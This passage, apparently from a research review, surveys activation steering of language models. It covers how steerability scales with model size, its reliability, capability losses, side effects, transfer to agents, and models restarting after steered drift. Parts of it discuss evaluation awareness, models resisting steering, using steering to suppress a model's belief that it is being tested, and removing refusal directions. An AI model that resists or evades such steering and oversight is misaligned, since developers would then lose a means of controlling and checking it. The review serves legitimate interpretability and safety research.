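M = (1/n) Σ ∇f(xᵢ) ∇f(xᵢ)ᵀ

Here xᵢ stands for the activations on prompt i, n is the number of prompts, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row, so each term is a square table of products. In the next round, the RFM uses M to give more weight to differences along directions that affected the prediction. After several rounds, the researchers use the top eigenvector of M, the direction in which the predictor is most sensitive, as the steering vector for that layer.

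The mean difference includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of prompts, whereas the RFM gives more weight to the differences that best distinguish them. Beaglehole and colleagues found that the RFM could steer some concepts that earlier contrastive methods could not. During generation, they add a vector to every token at each steered layer, with a coefficient chosen separately for each concept and model. Patringenaru reports that finding the vector takes less than a minute on a single graphics processor.

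The finding covers far more concepts than the studies of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and tuning the coefficient avoids the unfair comparison that a fixed coefficient can create. But it doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from size, because the larger models were also newer. A newer model has usually learned from more text and had better chat training, either of which could make it more likely to adopt a persona and better at it.

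A later study shows how much the result depends on finding the right vector. In *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*, Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) ran the same 512 concepts on Llama 3.1 8B and changed only which token they took the activations from. Every prompt ends with the same few formatting tokens, including one that opens the label for the assistant's turn and one that closes it. The table shows the share of concepts they steered successfully with vectors from each of these two tokens, and with a method that chooses the token separately for each layer.

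| Concept class | Opening token | Closing token | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
| Lovers of a place | 76.7% | 20.0% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 46.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Experts | 36.3% | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Average | 61.3% | 49.3% | 78.2% |

The attention method picks the token that attends most to the added instruction. Fears looked almost impossible to steer with vectors from the closing token, but vectors from the opening token worked for about three quarters of them. Moods showed the opposite pattern, so testing only one token would have led to the wrong conclusion about one of the two classes.

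Davarmanesh and colleagues also changed the labels used to train the RFM. An instruction to speak as someone afraid of snakes strongly affects the answer to a question about one's greatest fear, but has little effect on the answer to a question about the colour of the sky. The researchers therefore labelled each prompt with the amount of attention on the instruction, instead of labelling both prompts 1. With this change and the choice of token, the success rate on the 8-billion-parameter model rose to about 95%.

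The *Science* study had used the closing token, which gave 49.3% on this model. Larger models might have looked more steerable in that study because the closing token happened to work better on them. An 8-billion-parameter model now reaches 95%, so a larger one can improve on it by at most five percentage points on this benchmark. Davarmanesh and colleagues also improved steering on Llama 3.3 70B and several Qwen models, so better extraction helps at more than one size.

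Vectors can also fail for one concept in a model but work for another. In *Same recipe, different curves*, an informal test of three model families, the blogger bamdad computed vectors for a Mistral model several times. The formality vectors pointed in unrelated directions, with a cosine similarity of about −0.13, and their effect changed sign from run to run. The sentiment vectors had a similarity of 0.95 and worked well. A study that tested only formality would have concluded that Mistral was hard to steer, when the problem was the formality vector.

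### False facts in Gemma 3

*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, a 2026 blog post, reports the most pessimistic result. The author tried to make Gemma 3 models of different sizes answer "owl" when asked what type of bird a caracara is (it is a falcon). The steering vector was the difference between the activations at "owl" and at "hawk" in the sentence "The caracara is a(n) owl/hawk". The author increased the strength step by step and counted the responses that contained "owl". At each strength, the models also answered five simple Python questions, to show how much ability they had lost.

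Steering is useful only when it is strong enough to change the model's answer but weak enough that the model can still do other things properly. The smaller Gemma models had a range of strengths at which they gave the wrong answer, "owl", and could still write code. The larger models had no such range, because they became incoherent before they gave the wrong answer.

The post argues that this window may keep narrowing. More capable models would recover from stronger steering, so the lower limit would rise faster than the strength at which steering damages the model, until the two meet and no strength works. The author thinks resistance to steering could develop about as fast as evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which went from first signs to a serious problem in a year and a half. The comparison shows that a property of models can change quickly, but it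 isn't evidence that resistance to steering will.

Hao and colleagues found nearly the opposite in Llama 3, where the larger model tolerated a wider range of coefficients and reached the same peak. This range can therefore widen or narrow with model size, depending on the task and on what counts as damage.

The author repeated the test on the three smaller models with two more questions, one about the capital of Australia and one about a planet. This time the vectors contrasted a wrong answer with the right one, such as Sydney with Canberra. The window was again smaller in larger models. That makes the caracara result less likely to be a fluke, but the evidence still consists of three facts, one contrast pair for each, and five coding questions. Vectors from a single pair can vary greatly with the choice of text, as the stories of Scherbakov and colleagues showed.

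Another possible explanation is that larger models have learned the tested fact better. A small model may have learned little about what a caracara is, which leaves the vector little to override, while a larger model has to be pushed away from an answer it has learned well. The test would then measure how well each model has learned the fact more than how steerable it is in general.

The author used instilling a false fact as a stand-in for making a model believe that it isn't being tested, but also suggests that a well-known fact may be harder to change than a vague impression of being in a test. In the replies, they add that most of the difficulty probably comes from the choice of task, and perhaps from their own inexperience, but that the difference between model sizes worries them. They suspect that larger models recall facts through circuits spread over more layers, so a single vector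 can't override them all.

Several replies suggest that the method was too simple. One recommends steering more layers and asking more varied questions. Another suggests that the activations of larger models may follow more complicated shapes, so adding a straight vector takes them further from anything the model normally computes. A third commenter had tested their own method, which steers through the model's weights instead of adding a vector to its activations, on Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 12 billion parameters. They saw no clear limit from scale. Although the commenter was reporting on their own method, the result is a relevant counterexample because the models belong to the same family.

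The author replies that better methods would be welcome but would leave developers in a weaker position, because they would have to keep finding new methods as models grew instead of relying on one they know will work. The author presents the test as a warning sign and calls for a more careful experiment.

### What could explain the disagreement

The four comparisons differ in almost every important setting. The table lists the main ones.

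| Study | Models | What they steered | Layers steered | Strength | Result in larger models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ali and colleagues | Llama 2 Chat, 7B to 70B | Refusal | One at a time | Fixed | Smaller peak effect |
| Hao and colleagues | Llama 3 Instruct, 8B and 70B | Personality, politics, safety | One | Range of raw coefficients | Same peak, higher usable coefficients |
| Beaglehole and colleagues | Several open models | 512 concepts | Nearly all | Tuned for each concept and model | More steerable |
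| *Steering Might Stop Working Soon* | Gemma 3 | Three false facts | Few | Range of strengths | Smaller usable range |

Differences in steering strength are the best-supported explanation. Hao and colleagues found that a coefficient of 1 in the smaller Llama 3 model corresponded to about 3 in the larger one. If Llama 2 behaved the same way, a fixed coefficient would bring the 7-billion-parameter model much closer to its peak effect, and the larger models would look harder to steer even if they could reach the same peak. Ali and colleagues name stronger vectors as a next step. Differences in strength wouldn't explain why their 13- and 70-billion-parameter models responded almost equally, since the larger one should have responded less.

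Only Wu and colleagues directly corrected for differences in relative steering strength between models. When they equalised it across five Qwen3 models, the apparent trend with size disappeared. The largest model had 14 billion parameters, so nobody has made this comparison at 70 billion.

The number of steered layers probably also matters. Adding a vector at nearly every layer means later layers are still steered even if the effect of the earlier vectors has faded. Davarmanesh and colleagues varied the number of steered layers on 25 of their concepts. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, steering all layers worked best. In the 70-billion-parameter model, steering about 70 of the 80 layers worked best, but steering roughly half worked nearly as well. Larger models therefore don't seem to need steering at every layer, though about 40 layers is still far more than the single layer that Ali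 and colleagues changed.

The best layers can also differ between models. Davarmanesh and colleagues measured how strongly each layer's attention responded to the instruction for a concept. In the 8-billion Llama model, layers 5 to 20 were the most responsive. In the 70-billion model, the most responsive layers were mostly in the first half, with another group at layers 65 to 75 for some concepts. In the 14- and 32-billion Qwen2.5 models, they were near the end. Choosing a layer for a large model by scaling up from a small one, as Tang and colleagues did for Qwen2.5-14B, could easily miss the most responsive layers. Searching every layer, as the Llama 2 and Llama 3 studies did, avoids this problem but can't find effects that need several layers at once.

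Whether steering gets stronger or weaker with model size may even depend on the concept. In *Representation Engineering*, a fixed honesty vector raised accuracy about twice as much on the 13-billion Llama 2 model as on the 7-billion one. Ali and colleagues tested refusal on the same two models and found a larger effect on the smaller one. The methods also differ, so this isn't a clean comparison, but results for one behaviour clearly can't be assumed to hold for all of them. A model can easily express a mood or persona without contradicting its factual knowledge. Steering it towards a false fact has to overcome that knowledge, which usually grows with size, and changing refusal has to overcome safety training.

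A model's behavior before steering also limits how much steering can change it. Suppose steering lowers the logit difference between refusing and complying by 1 in two models. If the first refuses with a probability of 0.78, about the level that Panickssery and colleagues measured in Llama 2 13B, the probability falls by 0.21. If the second starts at 0.95, it falls by only 0.08. These drops are close to the largest and smallest effects in the Llama 2 study, even though the logit change is the same in both models. Some of the decline in larger models could therefore come from their higher starting rates of refusal. Comparing the effects on the logit scale would show how much of the decline this explains.

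The studies also score their results differently. The Llama 3 vectors had equal effects on both models' multiple-choice answers and no clear effect on either model's free text, so whether there is an effect to compare depends on the answer format. The Gemma test counted the word "owl", which is weak evidence that the model accepted the false fact, because a confused response could also contain the word. The 512-concept benchmark scores the content of whole responses, so a larger model may score higher because it can write a more convincing character, even if the vector moves its activations no further than a smaller model's.

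Steering could also be less useful in a large model than in a small one, even if the vector works equally well in both, because the large model may follow written instructions better. *Mind the Coherence Gap*, a small weekend project, compared Auto Steer, a steering tool from the company Goodfire, with ordinary prompting and two other approaches on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. It tested ten goals, such as being humorous or imaginative, with 30 prompts for each. Used alone, Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and still produced less of the intended behaviour than a plain instruction. Combining it with an instruction produced the strongest behaviour, but coherence still fell. On the 70-billion model, a fairly simple approach that the post calls "Agentic" generally did better than Auto Steer on both coherence and the intended behaviour.

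Models of similar size can respond very differently to the same steering method. *SteeringControl* (2025) compared five methods on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B and found that success depended on the particular combination of method, model and behaviour. Poor combinations also severely changed behaviours that the researchers had not meant to steer. A difference between one 8-billion-parameter model and one 70-billion-parameter model therefore can't safely be attributed to scale. A convincing test would need several model families with several sizes in each, a search for the best vector and layers in every model, and the same relative steering strength in all of them.

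## How reliable steering is and what it costs in capability

Comparing model sizes means little if the same vector works on one question and has the opposite effect on the next. From 2024 onwards, researchers measured how often steering succeeds and how much it reduces capability, mostly in models with 1.7 to 12 billion parameters. None of these studies added vectors to a 70-billion-parameter model, so the tests by Hao and colleagues on Llama 3 remain the main evidence on how much added vectors reduce a larger open model's capability.

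### Inputs that move the wrong way

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) was an early broad test of steering. According to the summary in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025), CAA worked for some concepts, but many others didn't respond at any layer or strength, and for a few "anti-steerable" concepts the vector had the reverse of its intended effect. Irrelevant biases also explained part of the effect on individual inputs. For example, a vector might favour the answer labelled (A) regardless of its content.

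Braun and colleagues looked for the cause, using the same 36 multiple-choice datasets and the same model, Llama 2 7B Chat. Each dataset covers one behaviour or attitude. They computed each vector from 250 examples and tested it on 500 others. They also tried seven ways of writing the contrasting texts, such as filling in the answer letter, adding an instruction or showing five worked examples first.

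Steering raised the average preference for the intended answer with all seven formats, but it lowered that preference on 29 to 43% of the questions, depending on the format. Across individual datasets, the share of questions where it did so ranged from 3% to 50%.

No format was clearly better than the others, even though they produced different vectors, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. Braun and colleagues conclude that the success of steering depends mainly on the behaviour. This conclusion may be too strong, since Davarmanesh and colleagues later made fears far easier to steer by taking the activations from a different token. Braun and colleagues also tested only one layer and mostly one steering strength.

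Two properties of the training activations predicted which behaviours would respond to steering. One is directional agreement, or how closely the differences from individual contrast pairs point the same way. If the difference points one way for two thirds of the questions and the opposite way for the rest, the average points the first way, and adding it pushes the other third in the wrong direction. Datasets whose differences agreed more closely had larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

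The other is how well the positive and negative activations separate along the steering direction. Braun and colleagues measure this with the discriminability index:

d′ = |μ⁺ − μ⁻| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

Here μ⁺ and μ⁻ are the average positions of the positive and negative activations along the direction, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4 and the two groups barely overlap. Raising both standard deviations to 2 lowers d′ to 1, and the groups overlap heavily. A developer can compute either measure before steering, but the evidence for both comes from one 7-billion-parameter model.

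An apparently conflicting result from Bas and Novak is compatible with this one. Across 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, they found no relation between the success of steering and the gap separating positive from negative examples (a correlation of −0.045). They used the size of the gap alone, whereas d′ divides it by the spread. Two widely scattered groups can be poorly separated even when the gap between them is wide.

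### Which behaviours respond

Bas and Novak also compared steering across different kinds of behaviour. They computed each vector from 200 examples, added it at layer 15 and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100 for the intended trait. The table compares the steered model with the same model given a short instruction to adopt the trait or character.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
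|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

They conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person.

The division is less clear in the paper's own search over steering strengths, where stock characters and formatting cues reached the highest peak scores, while personality traits and misaligned behaviours peaked lower. The ranking of those groups therefore depends on the steering strength. Public figures did worst in both comparisons, so that result is firmer.

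Steered answers were also much less relevant and coherent than prompted ones. They averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted answers averaged about 80 and 88. These averages cover all trials, probably including steering strengths that made the text incoherent, so a well-tuned vector would do better.

Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, used a stricter definition of success, which required a steered answer to express the concept and still respond coherently to the prompt. They tested 150 concepts on 50 prompts in three chat models of 1.7 to 3 billion parameters, at up to 45 steering strengths. The success rate rose with strength and then fell, as in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

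Averaged over all steering strengths, only 11 to 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and how the vector was computed. This average understates what tuning can achieve because it includes useless strengths, but the success rate was low at every strength. The best strength differed between concepts, and some concepts had a much narrower usable range than others, so using the same strength for every concept would miss many possible successes.

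Formatting was the hardest to steer. Steering toward formatting concepts, such as using emojis or writing in capitals, succeeded in 7 to 15% of attempts, compared with 13 to 30% for moves such as asking a clarifying question and 13 to 27% for personas and topics. Bas and Novak had mixed results with formatting too. Double spacing worked, but writing in capitals often fell below the prompting baseline. A fixed vector acts on every token in the same way, so it may be better at setting a general tone than at applying a rule about particular characters.

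Steering with mean-difference vectors had success rates of 18.7% for the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, 22.2% for the 2-billion Gemma and 16.1% for the 3-billion Llama. The rates don't consistently rise or fall with model size, and three models from different families are too few to establish a trend.

Fan and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict the outcome from the model's activations on the first few tokens it writes. The classifier achieved an F1 score of about 0.7 (1 is perfect) on concepts absent from its training data. That is accurate enough to save much of the computation needed to find a good steering strength, because a developer can abandon many bad settings before the model finishes its answer.

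### From chat to agents

Researchers usually tune steering on single questions in chat, but developers increasingly use models as agents, which work through a task over several turns and call software tools. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (Pinto, 2026) tested whether the same steering strength works in both settings. Pinto steered six models of 3 to 12 billion parameters towards or away from refusing requests, and gave the agents dummy tools that returned fixed results.

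He increased the strength in steps, fitted a curve to the responses, and compared the strengths at which steering reached half its full effect. Only the ratio in the last column can be compared between models.

| Model | Direction | Half-effect strength in chat | Half-effect strength as agent | Agent ÷ chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Towards refusal | 4.84 | 5.85 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Towards refusal | 17.8 | 17.5 | 0.99 |
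| Qwen2.5 7B | Towards refusal | 33.0 | 20.6 | 0.63 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Away from refusal | 17.0 | 6.2 | 0.36 |
| OLMo 2 7B | Away from refusal | 17.9 | 12.4 | 0.69 |
| Gemma 3 12B | Towards refusal | 2,320 | 1,434 | 0.62 |

The Llama model needed a stronger vector as an agent than in chat, four combinations needed a weaker one, and the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model showed no clear difference. A coefficient tuned in chat could therefore be too weak in one agent and far too strong in another. The fitted maximum effects were almost the same in both settings, but Pinto cautions that they don't show how much of the effect is usable, because the agent's text can become incoherent before the effect reaches its maximum.

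Comparing effects at only one steering strength can easily mislead. Steering Qwen2.5 7B towards refusal with the same vector had 10 times as much effect on the agent as in chat at one strength, and 0.84 times as much at another.

Pinto excluded two other combinations as untrustworthy. One of them would have shown the largest increase in required strength, but the agent's text had already collapsed at the strength taken from the curve. The results come from a single-author preprint and concern only refusal. They also show no pattern with model size, since the 12-billion-parameter Gemma model shifted about as much as the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and in the same direction.

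### A budget for lost capability

Most studies choose a steering strength by its effect on the target behaviour, then measure the damage to capability. Raj instead starts by setting a capability budget, the number of percentage points of accuracy he is willing to lose on any of three tests: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (picking the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene).

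For each behaviour, he computes CAA vectors from one set of questions and chooses the layer on a second set. He then measures behaviour and capability at strengths from −2 to 2. The capability score for a strength α is

C(α) = min L(α), taken over the three tests

where L(α) is the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy on one test. A strength is acceptable if C(α) is at least −ε, where ε is the budget. Among the acceptable strengths, he takes the one with the largest effect on behaviour. If every nonzero strength is too costly, he leaves the model unsteered.

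For example, suppose steering changes MMLU accuracy by an estimated −0.5 points, with an interval from −2 to +1, and the other two tests do better. C is then −2 points, so this steering strength exceeds a budget of 1 point but stays within a budget of 3. The rule requires evidence that the loss is small, which is stricter than requiring only that there be no evidence of a large loss.

The chosen layer and strength form the operating point, which Raj then freezes and tests on new questions. It passes only if it still changes the behaviour reliably and stays within the same budget on all three tests. If it fails, he doesn't look for a replacement, because choosing again after seeing the results would turn the final test into more tuning.

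Four models, seven behaviours and two steering directions gave 56 combinations for each budget.

| Budget | Combinations with a nonzero strength | Survived both tests | Survival rate | Share of all 56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 | 37.5% | 16% |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 | 72.7% | 71% |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 | 76.8% | 77% |

Under the strictest budget, 1 point, 32 of the 56 combinations had no acceptable strength even at the selection stage. As the last column shows, only 16% of all combinations ended with a setting that worked and held up. Relaxing the budget from 1 point to 3 helped far more than relaxing it from 3 to 5.

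The behavioural effects were stable. Steering raised the probability of the intended answer by an average of 0.125 during selection and 0.124 on the new questions. At the 1-point budget, 23 of the 24 operating points still changed the behaviour, but only 9 passed the capability tests again.

The other 15 may not all have lowered the score by more than a point. If steering changes 5% of the answers on a 1,500-question test, half for the better and half for the worse, the average change is zero. But the lower end of the confidence interval is about −1.1 points, so the vector would still fail the one-point limit. Raj acknowledges that the low survival rate may partly reflect this uncertainty. His selection rule probably adds to the failures, because it favours the strongest vector that only just passes.

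The ranking of the models also changed with the budget. At the 1-point budget, Mistral did best, with 4 of its 5 operating points surviving, while none of Llama 2's 3 survived. At the 3-point budget, Mistral did worst, with 8 of 14 surviving, and Qwen2.5 did best, with 12 of 14.

The control vectors had almost no effect on average, but the real vector did not always clearly outperform them. At every operating point, Raj compared the real vector with 20 vectors made from the same examples with shuffled labels. The real vector's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of theirs in 72.5% of cases. In the rest, a shuffled-label vector sometimes did about as well. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found a similar difference between models. A Llama model responded selectively to the vector for a task, while a Qwen model also responded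 to several other structured vectors of the same length.

### Damage outside the protected tests

Raj next measured two abilities that the budget didn't cover, at the operating points from the 3-point budget. Accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell by an average of 10.2 percentage points, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6%. A vector can therefore stay within a 3-point budget on multiple-choice tests and still reduce accuracy in mathematics by far more.

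The mathematics result is imprecise because Raj used only 64 questions. The confidence interval for the drop excluded zero in only 14 of the 56 settings. But the drop tended to be larger at higher relative strength, as it would be if steering caused it. The relation with relative strength was stronger for perplexity, with a rank correlation of 0.82.

Steering may impair mathematics more because the model has to write a chain of steps, and an error in any of them can spoil the answer, whereas a multiple-choice test scores a single choice. The persona experiments that relied on MMLU could therefore have missed this loss. Arditi and colleagues found almost no change on GSM8K after removing the refusal direction from models of up to 72 billion parameters, so adding vectors may impair mathematics more than removing a direction does. However, their method, behaviours and question sets all differed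 from Raj's.

Work by Shih and colleagues suggests that the damage may come from the length of the vectors. They built vectors from the outputs of selected attention heads to make a model perform a task, such as translating a word from English to Spanish. They compared the length of each vector with the natural change in activations between a prompt that demonstrates the task correctly and one with scrambled examples. The effective vectors were 77 times as long as the typical natural change in the Qwen model and 26 times as long in the Llama model. When the researchers shortened the vectors to the natural length, the vectors had little effect.

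Steering can therefore succeed even when it pushes the activations far outside their usual range at that layer, which would make damage to other computations unsurprising. Shih and colleagues didn't test whether these large shifts cause such damage. They chose the two settings because steering worked well there, so the ratios may not be typical.

Raj's vectors also carried over unevenly to free text. He used 24 prompts for each of three behaviours and had a judge model score the answers from 0 to 4. Sycophancy scores moved as intended, averaging 1.35 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with the vector added. Subtracting the refusal vector lowered the refusal score from 2.62 to 2.25, but adding it also lowered the score slightly, to 2.51. Hallucination scores rose whether he added or subtracted the vector.

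In 12 of 288 free-text comparisons, at least one version of the model kept writing until it reached the 4,096-token limit, another failure that multiple-choice answers can't show. All 12 involved Llama 3.1, steered either away from refusal or towards hallucination. Raj removed these comparisons before the judge scored the answers, so the averages leave out some of the worst outputs.

Vectors also had weaker effects on subjects other than the one they were computed from. Raj computed sycophancy vectors from questions about politics and tested them on questions about language-processing research, then did the reverse. Steering shifted sycophancy in the intended direction in 14 of 16 cases, but the effect was statistically clear in only 9. Where steering had worked on the original subject, the typical effect on the new one was a little under half as large.

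Raj kept the four models close in size to compare model families, so his results don't show whether the usable range grows or shrinks in larger models.

### Side effects on other behaviours

Steering can also change how a model behaves without lowering its test scores. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) maps these effects in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen2.5 7B for 67 behaviours, including concision, thoroughness and the detection of harmful intent.

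For each behaviour, they computed a mean-difference vector and found the range of strengths over which the text stayed intact. They sampled answers at five strengths within that range, on 96 prompts, and a judge model scored every answer from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. This took about 128,000 answers per model. For each pair of behaviours, they fitted a straight line to the scores:

Δᵢⱼ = wᵢ · Mᵢⱼ

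The slope Mᵢⱼ is the change in behaviour j per unit of steering on behaviour i, and wᵢ is the width of the usable range. Δᵢⱼ is therefore the total change in j across that range.

Depending on the model, 47 to 52 of the 67 vectors reliably changed the behaviour they targeted, and these vectors also changed an average of 22 to 33 other behaviours each. A typical significant side effect changed a score by 0.20 to 0.25 points on the four-point scale, compared with about 0.007 for random vectors. Some vectors affected many more behaviours than others. In the smaller Gemma model, the vector for initiative affected 36 other behaviours, while the vector for detecting harmful intent affected only 9.

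One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in these effects, ranging from models taking more initiative and explaining more to models becoming terse. A developer who wants only more initiative will therefore probably get longer explanations too. Answer length alone accounted for at most 19% of the measured effects, so it doesn't fully explain the pattern.

Steering towards one behaviour often had a different side effect on a second behaviour than steering towards the second had on the first. In the smaller Gemma model, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours with clear effects both ways, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

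This undermines a safety check that developers sometimes use. They take a low cosine similarity between a new vector and, say, a refusal vector as a sign that the new vector won't affect refusal. But the similarity of A to B equals that of B to A, so it can't predict when two vectors will affect each other's behaviour in opposite directions. The best similarity measure explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects, and similarity to the refusal direction had no positive correlation with the effect on refusal. Raj also found only a weak correlation (0.29) between the similarity of two vectors and the effect of one on the other's behaviour.

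Ong and colleagues built a better forecast from ordinary, unsteered text:

M̂ᵢⱼ = (Wvᵢ) · rⱼ

The matrix W estimates how a change at the steering layer will appear a few layers later, vᵢ is the steering vector, and rⱼ is a probe that detects behaviour j in the later activations. Because vᵢ and rⱼ have different roles, the forecast effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j can differ from that of steering j on i. Among the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, the forecast got the sign right 68 to 78% of the time, compared with 50 to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. It was less accurate about their size, which was better predicted by how easily the affected behaviour changes in general, but measuring that requires steering the model first.

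About 33% of the tested pairs showed a side effect in the 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, compared with 49% in the 12-billion one. Side effects might therefore be more common in larger models, but the share was 50% in the 7-billion Qwen model. The usable ranges also differed between models, and a wider range makes an effect easier to detect, so Ong and colleagues compare the size of effects only within a model.

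### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

A developer who can steer a model can usually also prompt or fine-tune it, so any capability lost to steering matters mainly in comparison with those methods. In 2025 Zhengxuan Wu, Aryaman Arora and colleagues released AxBench, a benchmark that compares the three methods on 500 concepts. One result is in the paper's subtitle, *Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*.

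Some researchers responded to AxBench by developing stronger methods, and trained vectors such as A-PSR now score higher than prompting on the benchmark's combined measure. Others questioned the benchmark itself. Fan and colleagues rejected its list of concepts, which come from SAE features, because many, such as "terms related to multi-layer structures or systems", are too narrow to fit ordinary requests. Yang and colleagues point out that AxBench measures only two side effects, relevance and fluency.

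They therefore repeated the comparison with a wider set of tests that also covered mathematics, general knowledge, bias, truthfulness and jailbreaks. They took the equally weighted average of eleven measures of damage and plotted it against how strongly each method made the model express the concept. For the prompting baseline, a language model wrote a short context for each concept.

On both models tested, every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than prompting also did more damage on average. Steering could do less damage than prompting on individual measures, so a developer who cares mainly about one of those measures might prefer it. Its strength can also be adjusted, and it can push a concept further than the prompts did. At low strengths, some vectors improved unrelated scores, and reversing those vectors removed the gain or turned it into a loss.

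Yang and colleagues also tested whether methods built with English examples worked on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives results for Gemma-2-2B-it. The first three columns use a scale from 0 to 2, and the last shows how much of the improvement in the combined score remained in the other languages. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added parameters. A-PSR adds trained vectors at every layer and varies their strength from token to token.

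| Method | Gain in concept, English | Loss of relevance, English | Loss of relevance, other languages | Improvement retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 100% |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 92% |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 92% |
| Mean difference | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 46% |

Answers steered with the mean-difference vector expressed the concept about as strongly in the new languages as in English, but they were much less relevant to the question. A test that scored only the concept would have missed this drop in relevance. In English, steering with the plain mean difference expressed the concept less than prompting did and still reduced relevance more. Much of the evidence on scale may therefore reflect the limits of this method as much as those of steering in general.

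The mean difference had one advantage in that it needed little data. With only a few examples, it achieved a relatively large share of the effect it had with all 144, whereas A-PSR and LoRA needed more examples to approach their full performance.

The comparison used two models from the same family, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A-PSR raised concept expression by 1.20 points on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with average damage of 0.11 and 0.12, so its trade-off was almost the same at both sizes. Yang and colleagues steered most of the other methods at layer 20 in both models, which is about three quarters of the way through the smaller model's 26 layers but only about halfway through the larger model's 42. For those methods, a difference between the models could come from the layer's relative depth instead of model size.

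## Whether models notice and recover from steering

Researchers who steered GPT-2-XL didn't report it ever commenting on the change in its text. Some larger chat models, however, drift off topic, then write something like "Wait, that's not right" and start again. Some answer yes when asked whether a researcher has added a concept to their activations. These responses could draw on three separate abilities: recognising that the text so far is off topic, detecting the added vector, and staying on topic while the vector is still active, which is the only one that would make steering less effective.

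### Explicit restarts in Llama 3.3 70B

McKenzie and colleagues looked for restarts in five chat models. They asked 38 practical questions, such as how to fold a fitted sheet, and steered every token of the answer with an SAE feature unrelated to the question. For each question, they excluded the 100 features most active in the model's normal answer. They also left out abstract features where they could, because drift towards an abstract idea is harder to recognise. They calibrated the steering strengths so that first attempts averaged about 30 out of 100.

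A judge model, Claude 4.5 Haiku, scored every attempt and counted a new one only where the response explicitly started over. Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of 4,877 steered responses. About half of those restarts led to a better score, so 3.8% of steered responses improved after a restart. That rate was below 1% for Llama 3.1 8B and for Gemma 2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters. None of 7,892 unsteered responses restarted, so the steering caused the restarts. Four other judge models also ranked Llama 3.3 70B first, and vectors computed from Wikipedia articles instead of SAE features gave a similar rate of 3.6%.

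In one example, the researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B how to calculate probability while steering it with a feature for body positions. The model first wrote about standing, sitting and lying down, and scored 0. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and explained probability well enough to score 75. Its second attempt still included an irrelevant reference to Snell's law, which describes how light bends, so restarting reduced the influence of the steering but did not remove it.

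Restarts were most common at strengths slightly below the calibrated level. Weaker vectors caused too little drift to correct, and stronger ones made the text repetitive.

### What triggers a restart and what follows it

A model could restart its answer because it has read its own off-topic text. To test this, McKenzie and colleagues took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of steered, off-topic responses and had the unsteered model continue them as its own answer. It restarted in 7.0 to 13.5% of cases, depending on the length of the opening, and about 95% of those restarts improved the answer. Steering throughout the response made restarts on the same questions rarer (2 to 3%) and less successful (about half improved the answer). Since off-topic text is enough to trigger a restart, a restart isn't evidence that the model has detected the vector.

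Staying on topic afterwards is harder to explain. Once the model has written a few relevant sentences, they make further relevant text more likely, even under steering. The researchers measured this using 447 responses that contained a restart. Steered text scored 8.7 for relevance with no on-topic passage before it, 30.4 after an on-topic passage the model had written without steering, and 54.5 after the model's own restart. Recent on-topic text therefore accounts for about half of the improvement, and the researchers suggest that the rest could come from the wording of the correction or from some internal resistance to the vector.

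Selection may also explain part of the gap between 30.4 and 54.5. By definition, the later attempt scored higher than the first in all 447 responses, while the comparison texts were not selected for success. The gap therefore probably overstates how much a typical restart helps.

McKenzie and colleagues also looked for the features involved by comparing the model's activations on answers paired with the right question and with the wrong one, which gave 26 candidates. Setting all 26 to zero during steering lowered the restart rate from 7.4% to 5.5% and the rate of successful restarts from 3.8% to 2.8%. Setting random features with similar activity to zero caused no such drop, so the 26 features contribute to restarts. But about half of them were no more active on wrong answers than on right ones, so they don't look like a dedicated detector of off-topic text. On 20 new questions, setting the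 26 features to zero lowered the rate of successful restarts from 5.0% to 3.8%, a difference of only three responses with about 240 in each condition.

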